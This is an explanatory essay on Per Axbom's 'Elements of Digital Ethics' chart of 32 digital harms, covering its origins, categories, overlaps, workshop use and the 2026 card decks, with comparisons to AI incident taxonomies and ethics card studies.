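# Per Axbom's "The Elements of Digital Ethics" and the AI ethics chart that grew out of it

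## What is "The Elements of Digital Ethics", and why did Per Axbom make it?

"The Elements of Digital Ethics" is a one-page chart of 32 sources of harm in digital products and services. Per Axbom, a Swedish designer and teacher, published it on 1 March 2021. Each "element" is a tile with a short name, such as "Exclusion" or "Attention economy", and the tiles form six sections: Organisation, Machine, Society, Human, Supervision and Environment. Axbom meant the chart for people who build digital services and those who teach them. Axbom's *The Elements of AI Ethics* (2023) builds on it with a second chart, about the harms of artificial intelligence.

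On the chart's page, Axbom defines digital ethics as a form of applied ethics in which organisations and professionals "work with the intent to eliminate and mitigate harmful outcomes" of their digital products and services. Applied ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with practical decisions in a particular field, such as medicine. Normative ethics is the more general study of how people should act and why, and meta-ethics is the study of what moral judgements are.

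In a companion essay, Axbom argues that a team on a tight budget has to set aside time to think about what its work does to people, but does not have to agree on a moral theory. He expects most of that thinking to be consequentialist, judging acts by their results, though he would also like teams to discuss what sort of people they want to be.

The definition is about harm and hardly mentions doing good, so a service that neither hurt nor helped anyone would satisfy it. This partly explains why the chart looks as it does.

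### Axbom's work before the chart

Axbom is an independent consultant, educator and writer who describes himself as a communication theorist and digital designer. He was born in Liberia, grew up in Saudi Arabia and Tanzania, and has worked with the web since the mid-1990s. He has argued for accessible design for more than twenty years.

Axbom seems to have turned to ethics in about 2016. In *Noteworthy*, a list of his own work, he describes a talk in Lisbon that May as his first in English on the ethics of design, and recalls that it felt like the start of something new. On the chart's page, he wrote in March 2021 that he had spent "the last five years reading, teaching and having conversations" about what causes harm in digital work, which also suggests a start in 2016.

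By 2018 Axbom had a workshop, "Mostly Harmless", which he took to EuroIA, an information architecture conference, in Dublin. In his slides, *Mostly Harmless*, he lists half a dozen moral theories and then some two dozen more, but he doesn't go on to use them. He asks "why?" three times, and answers that people call for ethics because design is hurting people, that it keeps hurting them because the harm is invisible, and that the harm is invisible because nobody evaluates it. He therefore advises designers to measure how their own products hurt people, which they can start doing without having read any philosophy.

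The Zürich version of the workshop, in February 2019, has something close to a first draft of the chart. Axbom (2019), in *Mostly Harmless at WIAD Zürich 2019*, listed six ways in which people get hurt online and went on to define eight. Six of the eight definitions turn up again, lightly reworded, in slides from August 2022, Axbom's *How to Build the Good and Responsible Thing* (2022), but by then they carry the names of elements:

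| Harm in the 2019 workshop | Element with nearly the same definition in the 2022 slides |
|---|---|
| Covert pushing | Behavior suppression |
| Naive exclusion | Exclusion |
| Naive recklessness | Naive recklessness |
| Conflict negligence | Rampant harassment |
| Algorithmic bias | Algorithmic injustice |
| Ecosystem negligence | Supply chain neglect and Ecological neglect |

The first row is the loosest match. In both sets of slides, the harm is design that covertly steers people, but on the chart's web page, "Behavior suppression" means people holding back because someone may be recording them. Two of the 2019 harms have no tile of their own: the neglect of especially vulnerable people, and "covert warfare", Axbom's term for hidden manipulation of a population, as in election interference.

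So about seven of the 32 elements can be traced to the 2019 Zürich list. Most of the others are of a different kind. The list is largely about what designers and their employers do or fail to do, while the chart also covers the conditions they work under, such as weak regulation, poor training and concentrated power. Nothing in the list corresponds to the chart's Supervision section.

After the workshop and before the chart, Axbom published *Digital compassion* (2019), a 96-page handbook for people who buy or build digital services, translated from the Swedish *Digital omtanke*. The Swedish edition's contents page lists a chapter whose title means "How we do harm with digital services", and others on bad decisions, useful friction and ways of valuing impact. At the time, Axbom was also teaching at Nackademin, a vocational college, and at Jönköping University.

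Axbom also points readers of the chart to *Digital Ethics*, his public collection of links on the subject. He has kept adding to it, so it doesn't reliably show what he had read by March 2021. For example, it includes a post of 22 April 2021 by the writer Cory Doctorow about software that monitors students' faces during exams.

Axbom's talk *What does AI have to do with Human Rights?* looks like a forerunner of the chart, but he gave it more than ten months later. He gives the date as 20 January without a year, but the transcript refers to a Google fix "still in place in 2022" and to the recent death of Desmond Tutu, who died in December 2021, which puts the talk in January 2022. It is still useful for understanding his motives. He describes meeting a young maize farmer in Mozambique, when he was 19, who could not build a business because the United States kept sending its surplus maize as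 free food aid. Axbom says his distrust of help designed without asking the people it is for came from that conversation. He may not have told the story until after he made the chart, but he already had the distrust by 2018, when his slides included a similar case about donated clothes and the collapse of textile manufacturing in East Africa.

### Why the chart lists harms

A few months after the Zürich workshop, Axbom wrote on Twitter that the key to digital ethics is having ways of "always listening to the voices of those who keep being harmed", rather than finding a set of rules. He added in a reply that it leads to "accelerated inequality and oppression" when a select few write the guidelines and insist that these speak for the many people who go unheard.

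Judging from only two posts, Axbom seems to worry that the people who write guidelines tend to be those whom technology already suits, so they leave out harms they don't know about because they have never experienced them. He counted himself among these people. One of the Dublin slides describes him as a white, middle-aged, privileged designer whose ability to assess risk is "greatly impaired", and ends with "I am not a person you should trust for answers."

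This is an awkward position for someone who then lists 32 harms. The chart is also the work of a select few, since Axbom made it alone after "months of research, reading and rumination". In the companion essay, he defends the elements as real concerns that came from the media, subject experts and makers of digital products. Those are reasonable sources, but they include the people who keep being harmed only at second hand.

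A list of harms has one advantage over a list of rules when its author has blind spots. Readers can add a harm they know is missing, whereas a team may take a missing rule to mean that it is free to go ahead. For example, Christina Hendricks, who writes about teaching at the University of British Columbia, reviewed the chart in *Elements of Digital Ethics by Per Axbom (Ed Tech Ethics Part 3)* and suggested adding the damage that the attention economy does to mental health and relationships, and the physical effects of the postures that devices require.

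Axbom's other reason comes from teaching, where he has found that the more examples of dilemmas people see, the better they understand the importance of digital ethics and the more willing they are to talk. He gives no data for this, but it explains why he wanted the chart full of recognisable problems. He reports two common complaints, that the elements describe only bad outcomes and that they give people nothing to aspire to. He answers that he tied the elements to real situations to make them useful, and that the chart is "an artefact to encourage conversation", with no instructions on how to act.

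That answer explains what the chart is for, but it doesn't address the second complaint. Under the Ethics Centre's *Principles for Good Technology* (2019), designers should ask why they would want to build something before asking whether they can. What they build should do more good than harm, and even then they should reduce its bad effects as far as they can. They should never design technology in which people are "merely a part of the machine". A team can use these principles to test a new product before it has hurt anyone. The chart is weaker for this purpose because Axbom based it on complaints that people had already made.

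A set of aims can also be concrete. *The Digital Ethics Compass* (2024), from the Danish Design Center, starts from aims such as "avoid manipulating" and "give users control" and adds questions a company can answer, such as whether its users know they are dealing with an automated system.

Axbom's essay contains one of the better arguments for principles. He explains principlism, an approach common in healthcare that rests on four principles: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. He tells readers to pay particular attention to justice. A team can bring large benefits to some people and mean no harm to anyone, yet still distribute the burdens and benefits unfairly. The principle of justice gives the team a reason to stop. The same team can learn where to look from a tile marked "Exclusion", but not how much exclusion is too much or what would be worth giving up to reduce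 it.

The contrast is also less sharp than the 2019 posts suggest. Names like "Algorithmic injustice" and "Ecological neglect" are already judgments, and calling an algorithm unjust requires some idea of justice, so the chart contains unstated principles. Axbom had also changed his position by the time of the essay, in which he hopes that more organisations will adopt codes of ethics tied to real accountability, and argues that the industry needs to spell out which acts are wrong in themselves, whatever the law allows. This is hard to reconcile with the posts, unless the condition that a code be "inclusive" accounts for much of the difference. The card decks he now publishes in *Axbom's Playing Cards* include a set of 13 principles for good technology alongside the elements.

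The chart seems most useful at an early step, when a team is working out what to discuss, and the team will need something else to reach a decision. Hendricks came to a similar view after setting out to write principles for choosing learning technology. She still thought her university should have them, but the more she read, the more they seemed like a small part of the job.

### What Axbom published

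The chart is an image with an accompanying web page. The image contains the title, the names of the sections and elements, a licence, a web address and the line "March 1, 2021 • 1.0". Axbom was still showing version 1.0 in his slides of August 2022 and in *Digital Ethics as a Driver of Design Innovation* (November 2023). The web page briefly summarises every element. According to a note dated 1 May 2022, he removed a description of algorithms "progressing autonomously" from this text because it could mislead people about who is accountable. He also writes that there are "currently" six sections and 32 elements, so he evidently expected to revise the chart itself.

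Readers can download the chart as a high-resolution image or a PDF, and there is a Swedish edition. Its Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 4.0 licence lets anyone copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they credit Axbom and release their own version on the same terms. He suggests using it as an everyday tool, a conversation starter, a teaching outline and a reference in risk assessments. He writes that he does not oppose digital technology, and that the chart should make people choose more carefully, not discourage them from building things.

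The chart resembles the periodic table in little more than the word "elements" and its rows of tiles. A tile's position shows only which section it belongs to. In the periodic table, elements are ordered by the number of protons in the atom, and those in the same column have similar outer electrons and so react in similar ways. This is how Dmitri Mendeleev could use the gaps in his table to predict undiscovered elements, but no gap in Axbom's layout points to a 33rd harm. The tiles have no symbols or numbers. The card version, Axbom's *Elements of Digital Ethics*, has codes such as "or01" and "ma01", but these only mark the section and the running order. Axbom doesn't make the comparison on the chart's page either, where he calls it a chart, a diagram and an artefact. In his talks he prefers to speak of maps, which suits the chart better.

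In a 2022 exchange on the social network Mastodon, Axbom wrote that the chart would in time become "the skeleton of my next book". On a website for the draft, he said he aimed to finish writing by summer 2024. The publishing platform Ghost lists the site as "a book in progress", and the newest posts in Ghost's *The Elements of Digital Ethics by Per Axbom* date from May 2023. The book does not seem to have come out. The most recent title in Axbom's *Books* is *Digital Compassion*, and when he marked the chart's fifth anniversary in March 2026, he announced a set of interactive playing cards and did not mention a book.

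## Which harms does the chart list, and how well do its categories hold together?

Axbom sorts the 32 elements into six sections. Organisation covers the companies and public bodies that build digital services, and Machine covers qualities of the technology that make harm worse. Society covers effects on shared values and opportunities, and Human covers effects that people feel more directly. Supervision covers the difficulty of controlling all this at national level, and Environment covers problems that makers tend to dismiss as secondary. The table condenses Axbom's descriptions from the chart's web page.

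| Section | Element | What Axbom means by it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Lack of ethical ownership | Nobody has explicit responsibility for ethics in daily work |
| | Ethicswashing | Codes, boards and donations give an appearance of care without substance |
| | Monoculture | A narrow group of makers builds for people like themselves |
| | Power concentration | A few people hold power and put their own needs first |
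| | Unaccountability | Few mechanisms hold makers responsible for harm |
| | Digital gaslighting | Users come to believe that the harm is their own fault |
| | Digital obfuscation | Companies hide important terms in obscure places or innocent wording |
| | Naive recklessness | Overconfident organisations handle personal data carelessly |
| Machine | Algorithmic injustice | Automated decisions reproduce prejudice and spread it further |
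| | Invisible decision-making | Code becomes too complex or too secret for people to understand |
| | Psycho-engineering | Systems use detailed personal data to predict and change behaviour |
| | Viral reproduction | Digital creations spread beyond their creator's control |
| Society | Rule of quantity | Scores and rankings stand in for worth |
| | Technosolutionism | People assume that a social problem needs a digital answer |
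| | Attention economy | Businesses profit by competing for people's attention |
| | Surveillance capitalism | Businesses profit from knowing when people are easiest to persuade |
| | Rampant harassment | Platforms let people bully others anonymously, at any hour and at scale |
| Human | Exclusion | Design shuts people out because of language, disability or citizenship, for example |
| | Voice suppression | Makers listen to voices that are already strong |
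| | Abuse enablement | Connected devices give abusers control over their victims |
| | Privacy devaluation | People get used to paying with their own and their friends' data |
| | Behavior suppression | People hold back because someone may be recording or judging them |
| | Biometric abuse | Organisations collect bodily data that people can never replace |
| Supervision | Permanent impact | Leaked data and built-in values are hard to undo |
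| | Education defects | Training for digital professionals leaves out ethics and privacy law |
| | Regulation defects | Laws target one technology at a time and lag behind change |
| | Private public spaces online | Private companies control the places where public debate happens |
| | Geographic resistance | Digital services cross the borders that limit governments |
| Environment | Worker endangerment | Low-paid moderators have to look at violent and illegal material |
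| | Supply chain neglect | Makers ignore exploitation behind their hardware and software |
| | Unequal access | Many people have no internet access, or lose it during unrest |
| | Ecological neglect | Makers overlook the energy, transport and land that services use |

### Organisation and Machine

An employer could do something about most of the Organisation elements. Ethicswashing, for example, covers ethical codes, advisory boards and awards without substance, as well as donations to good causes that draw attention away from the product. A company that paid for online-safety lessons in schools, while its own app let strangers message children, would fit the description. Even if the lessons were excellent, Axbom would judge the effort by whether it made the company's own services less harmful.

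Digital gaslighting takes its name from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband manipulates his wife into doubting her sanity. Axbom uses the term for a company that knows far more about its product than its users do and uses that advantage to treat their worries as their own fault. His link collection, *Digital Ethics*, includes a March 2019 complaint by Cyd Harrell, a writer on civic technology. An app had done something that upset Harrell and then displayed congratulations with a sparkle icon. Harrell called this gaslighting without knowing whether anyone had meant it maliciously. The example only partly fits Axbom's definition, because the app contradicted Harrell's feelings but didn't blame Harrell for anything.

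Axbom describes the Machine elements as inherent qualities of machines. Under algorithmic injustice, he argues that automated systems take on the values and prejudices of the people who build them. In his August 2022 slides, he adds that the underlying information may be incorrect, and that algorithms carry out harmful decisions more efficiently because they work faster than people. His reading list for the same talk includes an article about Google Photos, which in 2015 labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Google responded by blocking the label, which stopped the insult but also prevented the software from finding actual gorillas, and did not show that its recognition had improved.

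Psycho-engineering is the most speculative of the 32 elements. Most of the others describe things that had clearly happened by 2021. Axbom expects machines to know more about people than people could ever know about themselves, and to steer them without their noticing. He contrasts this with behavioural economics, which he thinks still takes some account of consent. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data from millions of Facebook profiles to target voters, tried to do what Axbom describes, but there is little evidence that it changed many votes.

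"Inherent" is also the wrong word for much of this section. Axbom says that prejudice in an algorithm comes from its makers and that companies choose to keep their code secret. A system built to change behaviour also depends on somebody wanting that change. Only viral reproduction seems to be a property of digital material itself. The other Machine elements could go under Organisation, which would fit Axbom's view that people remain responsible for what their software does.

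### Society and Human

Several Society elements are established ideas that Axbom summarises without naming a source. Hendricks credits surveillance capitalism to Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes companies that turn people's behaviour into data and sell predictions based on it. Axbom's version focuses more narrowly on reaching people when they are most vulnerable to a message. The attention economy goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1971 that plentiful information makes attention scarce. Technosolutionism is close to what the writer Evgeny Morozov attacked as "solutionism" in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013).

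Axbom thinks people believe, without noticing, that a thing nobody can measure has no worth and that a measurement is a clear sign of worth. He groups these two beliefs under the rule of quantity. One of his examples is a person's number of friends. A social network that displays this number makes someone with 900 acquaintances look better off than someone with a dozen close friends, and it may display the number only because it can.

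The rule of quantity is in tension with ecological neglect, where Axbom complains that companies overlook environmental damage because nobody measures it. The two are compatible if his point is that people focus on whatever gets measured. But a team that discussed only the rule of quantity might decide to measure less, even though Axbom has long wanted designers to measure the harm they do.

Abuse enablement, in the Human section, is one of the most useful elements because it leads to features that a designer can change. In the 2022 slides, Axbom calls some new apps a "remote control for abuse". One reason is that a service often has a single main account owner, who may still control the lights, doors and cameras after a partner has moved out. In slides from November 2023, Axbom examines a device for tracking stolen items, which stalkers and abusive partners can also use to follow people.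 Someone without an iPhone may get no warning that a tracker is nearby, and someone who gets the warning may not understand it. The intended use is also risky, because owners who go after a stolen bag may end up facing the thief.

Privacy devaluation is partly about giving away other people's information. In a January 2021 post that Axbom saved in *Digital Ethics*, the journalist Zack Whittaker wrote that the audio network Clubhouse would let him invite others only if he gave it access to his contacts. He refused, because a reporter's contacts can reveal confidential sources. The people in an address book have no say in such an exchange, so one user's consent doesn't settle whether it is fair.

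### Supervision and Environment

Permanent impact covers actions that are hard to reverse. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people, who cannot replace them as they could a password. Axbom extends the idea to values. A society's views may change within a few decades, while a decision system keeps applying the views that prevailed when it was built.

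*Digital Ethics* illustrates geographic resistance with a case from May 2021, when Facebook failed to block a European privacy decision that threatened to stop it from sending data about Europeans to the United States. The case shows the conflict between a global service and regional law, but it is weak evidence that regional law is powerless, because the law was reaching a company based on another continent.

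The Environment section has a slightly misleading name, as only ecological neglect is about the natural environment. Axbom uses "environment" to mean whatever surrounds the making of a digital product and gets little attention because it isn't part of the product's purpose. His example of supply chain neglect is cobalt, which workers often mine for lithium batteries in conditions he compares to slavery. On his 2023 page about AI, Axbom points to Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), a map of the labour, data and natural resources behind a single Amazon Echo speaker. Few people who write software for such a speaker will ever meet a miner, and Axbom thinks this makes it easy for them to ignore a responsibility they still have.

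Axbom wrote in the 2021 description of unequal access that only slightly more than half the world's population had internet access. The share has grown since, but Axbom's 2026 card version still includes the sentence.

### Causes next to injuries

On a generous count, about ten of the chart's 32 elements name something that happens to people, such as rampant harassment. Most of the rest are reasons why such things happen or why nobody stops them. They include economic conditions such as the attention economy and technical properties such as viral reproduction. They also include a lack of ethical ownership, which a company can have for years without hurting anybody, if it is lucky.

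People who study AI failures usually try to separate harms from their causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, uses definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. An incident leads to harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights, while a hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. The paper also covers the factors that contribute to either. In these terms, education defects would be a contributing factor, and an abuser locking a former partner out of their home would be an incident.

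Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) found the same mixture when they tried to merge dozens of existing classifications of AI risk in *The AI Risk Repository*. Some sorted risks by cause and others by type of hazard or harm, and a broad cause such as "Diffusion of responsibility" had no counterpart among narrow categories such as "Noisy Training Data". They gave up on a single scheme and built two. The first records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. The second has seven subject areas, such as misinformation and privacy. It still mixes causes with harms, since it includes "Governance failure" alongside "Environmental harm", much as Axbom's chart includes regulation defects alongside ecological neglect.

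There is a reasonable case for mixing injuries with their causes. Farrand (2025), in *Complex online harms and assuring user agency*, argues that online harm works through whole "harm ecosystems", which we miss if we look for individual acts with direct causes. Axbom makes a similar point in a thread in *axbom's Twitter Archive*, where he writes that an ignored voice can lead to oppression, and oppression to loss of life. A team that wants to reduce harassment on its platform may well find that it needs to make someone responsible for dealing with it, which a chart of injuries alone wouldn't suggest.

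However, the chart has no arrows, so readers have to work out which elements lead to which. It also doesn't rank the elements, although in the same thread Axbom lists harms from loss of life down to hurt feelings and points out that they are not equal.

### Breadth and gaps

Hendricks reads the elements as "broad-ish areas" in which ethical concerns arise, not as principles or criteria. Axbom's *Digital ethics explained* similarly describes them as "topic areas" with potential for negative impact. The mixture of causes and injuries is less of a problem on this reading, because a group can discuss either.

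Hendricks most values the chart's breadth. She thinks it helps people see that the problems are many and complex, and that a few simple actions won't solve them. She also finds that this breadth can make the subject overwhelming, and wonders where anyone should start and what one person can do. Axbom concedes that the number of elements can have this effect.

Her suggested additions, harm to mental and physical health, point to a gap. Axbom mentions lost sleep under the attention economy and trauma under rampant harassment, but neither has its own tile. Bodily injury and financial loss hardly appear. *AI Harmonics* (2025) uses harm groups from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents. Most of the group names, such as physical, financial and reputational, refer to what is harmed. Someone who lost their savings to an online scam could find the right group there much faster than they could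 find a matching tile in Axbom's chart.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of reported AI incidents, started from a scheme with ten categories of harm. Like Axbom's chart, that scheme left out psychological harm, and the tracker had to add it.

### Overlaps

The theft of fingerprints from the US government would belong under both biometric abuse and permanent impact, and Axbom mentions fingerprints in both descriptions. It would also belong under naive recklessness if careless storage contributed to the theft. Personal data appears in every section except Environment: in Organisation as something companies mishandle, in Machine as material for prediction, in Society as a source of profit, in Human as something people give away too easily, and in Supervision as something nobody can take back.

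These are different problems, and a team could usefully discuss all of them. Other pairs of elements are harder to tell apart. Axbom starts his description of exclusion with people who lack "equal access to digital", yet unequal access is a separate element in another section. Monoculture and voice suppression both describe makers who don't hear from people unlike themselves.

The sections overlap because they don't divide the elements by a single criterion. Organisation is about who causes harm, Human about who suffers it, Supervision about who should control it, and Environment about what makers ignore. Worker endangerment fits at least two sections, Human and Environment, because moderators are people and makers ignore them. Axbom has since used a different arrangement for a deck of cards about the AI industry. Its four categories run roughly from what it takes to build AI to what AI leaves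 behind, which should make it easier to see where a new harm belongs.

None of this matters much for a chart meant to start conversations. If two groups in a workshop file the same problem under different tiles, they can discuss why. Someone counting incidents would have to choose one category. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, does this by labelling each incident according to where harm first occurred: in the system's own behaviour, in people's use of it, or in wider systems such as labour markets. This avoids double counting, but an incident that starts with a faulty output and ends with someone exploiting a user counts only as a faulty output.

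Even specialists haven't found categories that avoid overlap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether a scheme can cover everything without overlap and still be detailed enough to be informative. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) proposes 66 types of harm meant to be mutually exclusive, but they include both "AI Bias" and "Defamation", and a biased system could presumably defame someone.

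Counting doesn't always require separate categories either. In MIT's tracker, one incident can cause several types of harm, and the totals overlap. More importantly, the tracker records only individual incidents, so it leaves out harm that builds up across many events, such as the loss of jobs. The chart includes harms of this sort, such as the attention economy and the rule of quantity. A group can discuss how people came to judge friendship by numbers, even though the change can't be traced to one incident.

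### A definition that changed

Inconsistent definitions are a more serious problem than overlaps, because people can't discuss a harm properly if they mean different things by the same word. The clearest case is behavior suppression, which means self-censorship on the web page but manipulative design in the 2022 slides. Axbom was still using the slides' definition in November 2023.

The slides link to Axbom's article on confirmshaming, the practice of wording a refusal so that people feel bad about choosing it. Deceptive Design, a website that catalogues such tricks, credits him with an example from MyMedic, a seller of first aid kits. In 2018, visitors who didn't want notifications had to click on "No, I don't want to stay alive". According to Forrester's *It's Beginning To Look A Lot Like Manipulation*, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over designs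 that allegedly manipulated millions of people into paying for subscriptions and made it hard to cancel.

Self-censorship and manipulation call for different remedies. An employer whose staff are afraid to speak in recorded meetings should record less, while MyMedic only had to rewrite a button. The 2026 cards use the original meaning of self-censorship, with a question about how people behave when information about them is visible. This makes the chart consistent again, but it leaves the MyMedic button without an obvious tile. The button was in plain sight, so it doesn't fit digital obfuscation, which is about hidden terms. It also needed no data about anyone, so it doesn't fit psycho-engineering, which is about systems that know a great deal about their users.

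## How is the chart used in design teaching and workshops, and does it work?

Axbom uses the chart to plan lessons for his courses. He suggests two exercises for groups who find 32 elements too many to take in at once.

In the first exercise, each group picks three or four elements, each from a different section, and discusses what harms the combination brings to mind. Axbom's example combines unaccountability, psycho-engineering, the attention economy and regulation defects. He writes that it can lead to conversations about addiction, mental health and lack of sleep.

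He doesn't spell out the steps in between, but a group might work them out by considering a video app that plays the next clip automatically. The company earns more when people stay up late watching (attention economy). It can tell from each person's history which clip they will find hardest to resist (psycho-engineering). If they are exhausted at work the next day, nobody at the company has to answer for it (unaccountability), and the law may cover what the clips contain but not how the app serves them (regulation defects).

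Together, these four elements give a motive, a means and two reasons why nobody steps in, but none of them is an injury, so the group has to work out who gets hurt. The chart's mixture of causes and injuries makes harms harder to count, but it is useful here.

People doing the exercise can also make up a story to connect almost any of the more than 14,000 combinations of three or four elements from different sections. The story is only a guess until somebody checks whether the harm is happening. Groups that choose their own elements will probably pick ones they already associate with each other. Drawing them at random would produce less familiar combinations, though more of them would be unproductive.

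In the second exercise, the group takes services that people use every day and looks for both obvious and less obvious elements that apply to each. For a supermarket's loyalty app, privacy devaluation is an obvious choice, because customers trade a record of their shopping for discounts. Exclusion is less obvious, but it applies because customers without a smartphone pay more for the same food. People can check most of this by opening the app, so the exercise seems better suited to a team with an existing product.

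### The tools that follow the chart

Axbom teaches with several tools, including the chart. He draws on a separate mind map to write the syllabus for his course Ethics in Design. On his teaching page, he describes three main workshops, on digital compassion, accessibility and listening, and lists "Managing the Elements of Digital Ethics" only among further topics.

Axbom uses the chart mainly as an introduction in his talks. In August 2022 and November 2023, he showed the whole chart near the start, just after a slide warning designers that they can't keep using the same maps and expect the harm to disappear. He then went through eight elements in 2022 and six in 2023. Neither set of slides includes an exercise with the chart, and he did the analysis with other tools.

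Two of these tools appear only in the 2022 slides. Axbom showed a set of "impact cards" under the headings "Who?", "What?" and "How?", which a group can combine into a case such as a non-citizen, a loss of money and a lack of choice. The cards separate injuries from causes and cover health and finance, two gaps in the chart. He also asked designers to write a second story about their product. In the first story, a 36-year-old developer with social anxiety tries an AI therapist app and makes a new friend. In the second, a child with abusive parents confides in the same app and never gets help.

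Both talks include the "Inclusive Panda", a diagram of overlapping circles that looks like a panda's face. The head stands for everyone who takes part in a service. Axbom avoids calling them "users", because the word suggests people who use the service as its makers intended. The snout stands for the included, the people the team has in mind and invites to its usability tests. One ear stands for people the design excludes, and the other for people the makers don't want. Axbom was already teaching this way of thinking before he made the chart. In the 2019 Zürich workshop, he had participants consider the people they were not designing for.

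In November 2023, Axbom filled in a Panda for his example of a tag that tracks stolen belongings. The included are owners who want their things back, though even they have a problem when the battery runs out. The excluded are people who can't afford a tag or don't have an iPhone. The unwanted are thieves, stalkers and abusive partners.

In the worst case, which involves two of these groups, a stalker hides a tag in the bag of someone without an iPhone. The victim never bought the tag and may not know that such tags exist, so a company that tested it only with owners would never hear from victims.

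Axbom then moves on to impact mapping, which helps a team decide which problems to deal with first. The team writes down who might suffer and what might happen to them, and then answers four questions:

- How severe is the outcome?
- How likely is it?
- How much do the makers contribute to it through what they build?
- How disadvantaged are the people affected?

His example is about attackers who find and hurt people who want to protect their identity. He doesn't connect it to the tag, but a person hiding from a violent former partner fits it well. The harm could be fatal, the maker has supplied the means of finding the victim, and the victim can do little about it. The likelihood is harder to judge. Most buyers only want to find their own things, but if a company sells millions of tags, even a tiny share of abusive buyers means many victims.

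The answers are very different for a flat battery. It is almost certain to happen eventually, but the usual harm is a lost bag, and the owner could afford a tag in the first place.

The slides have no scale for the answers and no rule for combining them. A team that multiplied severity by likelihood, as many risk assessments do, would leave out the question about disadvantage. That would be a loss, because the question draws attention to people who can't easily protect themselves, and so brings in some of the concern for justice that the chart leaves unstated.

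A team could do all of this without the chart. The chart would probably help most early on, when its abuse enablement tile prompts someone to write "abusive partners" in the Panda's ear.

In an exchange that seems to be about the Panda (*axbom’s Twitter Archive—№ 27,122*), Axbom writes that he tells workshop participants they will never manage to map everyone. He thinks the tool helps because it gets them to talk about the people they have overlooked.

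Both talks also cover a remedy, which the chart lacks. Axbom recommends friction, a deliberate obstacle that gives people time to think. In his example, newcomers to a booking system have to watch a film that explains its code of conduct. The film reveals their five-character password one character every thirty seconds.

### The 2026 cards

Axbom launched interactive cards on the chart's fifth anniversary, and they are free to use online in English and Swedish. He started with two decks and has since added two about AI.

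Each card has the 2021 description, almost unchanged, and some questions for a team. The questions are the most useful addition, because a tile on the chart shows only the name of a problem. The best ones could lead a team to change its product. On the card for biometric abuse, Axbom asks, "Can we avoid collecting biometric information and still achieve the purpose or function?" A team that answers yes can remove the biometric collection. Other questions are vaguer, such as "How do we ensure that the efforts we make are meaningful?" on the ethicswashing card.

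Axbom also renamed three elements:

| Name on the 2021 chart | Name on the 2026 card |
|---|---|
| Privacy devaluation | Privacy loss |
| Private public spaces online | Private-public infrastructure |
| Worker endangerment | Worker exploitation |

"Privacy loss" is easier to understand, but it changes the meaning from devaluation, an attitude in which people stop caring what they give away, to something that happens to them. The description is still mostly about the attitude. "Private-public infrastructure" is broader than the old name, and one of its questions is about a service that whole nations come to depend on, but the description still covers only platforms for public debate. Readers of the name and the questions may therefore have a wider subject in mind than readers of the description.

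### Use by other people

Axbom wrote in the anniversary post that tutors and practitioners around the world had told him how they use the chart. He didn't give names or numbers, and few of these people seem to have written about it publicly. Syllabuses and research papers that use the chart are hard to find.

Hendricks gives the fullest outside account in *Elements of Digital Ethics by Per Axbom (Ed Tech Ethics Part 3)*, where she works through the sections with educational technology in mind. Her example of exclusion is students whose internet connection is too slow for a tool their course requires, and her example of technosolutionism is vendors who market directly to teachers and students. Tools that help a class collaborate can also help its members harass each other, so she wants universities to have a policy ready.

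Hendricks's most original reading is of worker endangerment. Axbom wrote mainly about content moderators, while she thinks of university staff whose job is to support tools they know to be harmful. This shows that the chart can lead readers to a problem in their own field, but she doesn't describe anyone using it to make a decision.

*Ethical Reflections on the Workforce for the Digital Transformation* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2022), a talk at the European Computer Science Summit in Hamburg, gives the chart one slide. Dodig-Crnkovic, a professor at two Swedish universities, presented it as a view of ethics from a profession's perspective. The talk also covers two of Dodig-Crnkovic's own ethics courses in some detail, but both predate the chart.

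### Evidence from similar tools

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the chart. The closest thing is a handful of student comments on Axbom's teaching page, and they don't mention the chart. One student found his course among the most mentally taxing so far because it forced the class to confront their own views on ethics. The comments are about whole courses and Axbom selected them, so they are weak evidence even about his teaching.

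In *The Moral-IT Deck*, Urquhart and Craigon (2021) tested a similar deck of 52 cards with questions about ethics, law, privacy and security. They ran five workshops, averaging two and a half hours, with 20 people in all, 16 of them academics. Each group described a technology and its main ethical risk, chose about five relevant cards and ranked them on a board. It then added safeguards and noted what might make them hard to put in place. Axbom's impact mapping doesn't include these last two steps.

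Participants often combined cards. For example, the two people working on smart transport used a card about responsibility to connect two clusters of cards. This gives some support to Axbom's exercise with three or four elements, although the Moral-IT groups had already chosen a technology and a risk.

Groups also understood the same card differently. Given a card about privacy in public, one group discussed photographs and recordings that include passers-by, another discussed car insurers that track drivers, and a third discussed a digital gift that might play an embarrassing song in front of strangers. Urquhart and Craigon consider this flexibility a strength. If they are right, loose definitions may matter less in a workshop than elsewhere, as long as the people at one table agree on what they are discussing.

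Some of the discussions ended without an answer. One group wanted to show people that its camera didn't store pictures, and considered depicting the data as a liquid that fills and empties a container. The members worried that this would trick people, since data doesn't behave like a liquid, but they never found a better explanation.

Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible & Inclusive Cards*, studied an online card deck in five one-hour workshops with 21 employees of a multinational technology company. The software assigned each question to a specific person, which made it harder for senior staff to take over. In a session that included interns, one participant said the tool made it "possible for everyone to talk".

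The discussions also revealed practical problems. One team realised that its web page might send disabled people to other pages that would send them straight back. The team agreed to raise this with colleagues, but the researchers didn't follow up, so we don't know whether anyone fixed the page.

In their study, groups got through between 4 and 13 cards in about 45 minutes, out of a deck with 106 questions, and mostly stayed with the introductory ones. Axbom's 32 cards have about 100 questions, so a team with an hour would cover only a small part of the deck, and his advice to pick three or four elements looks sensible.

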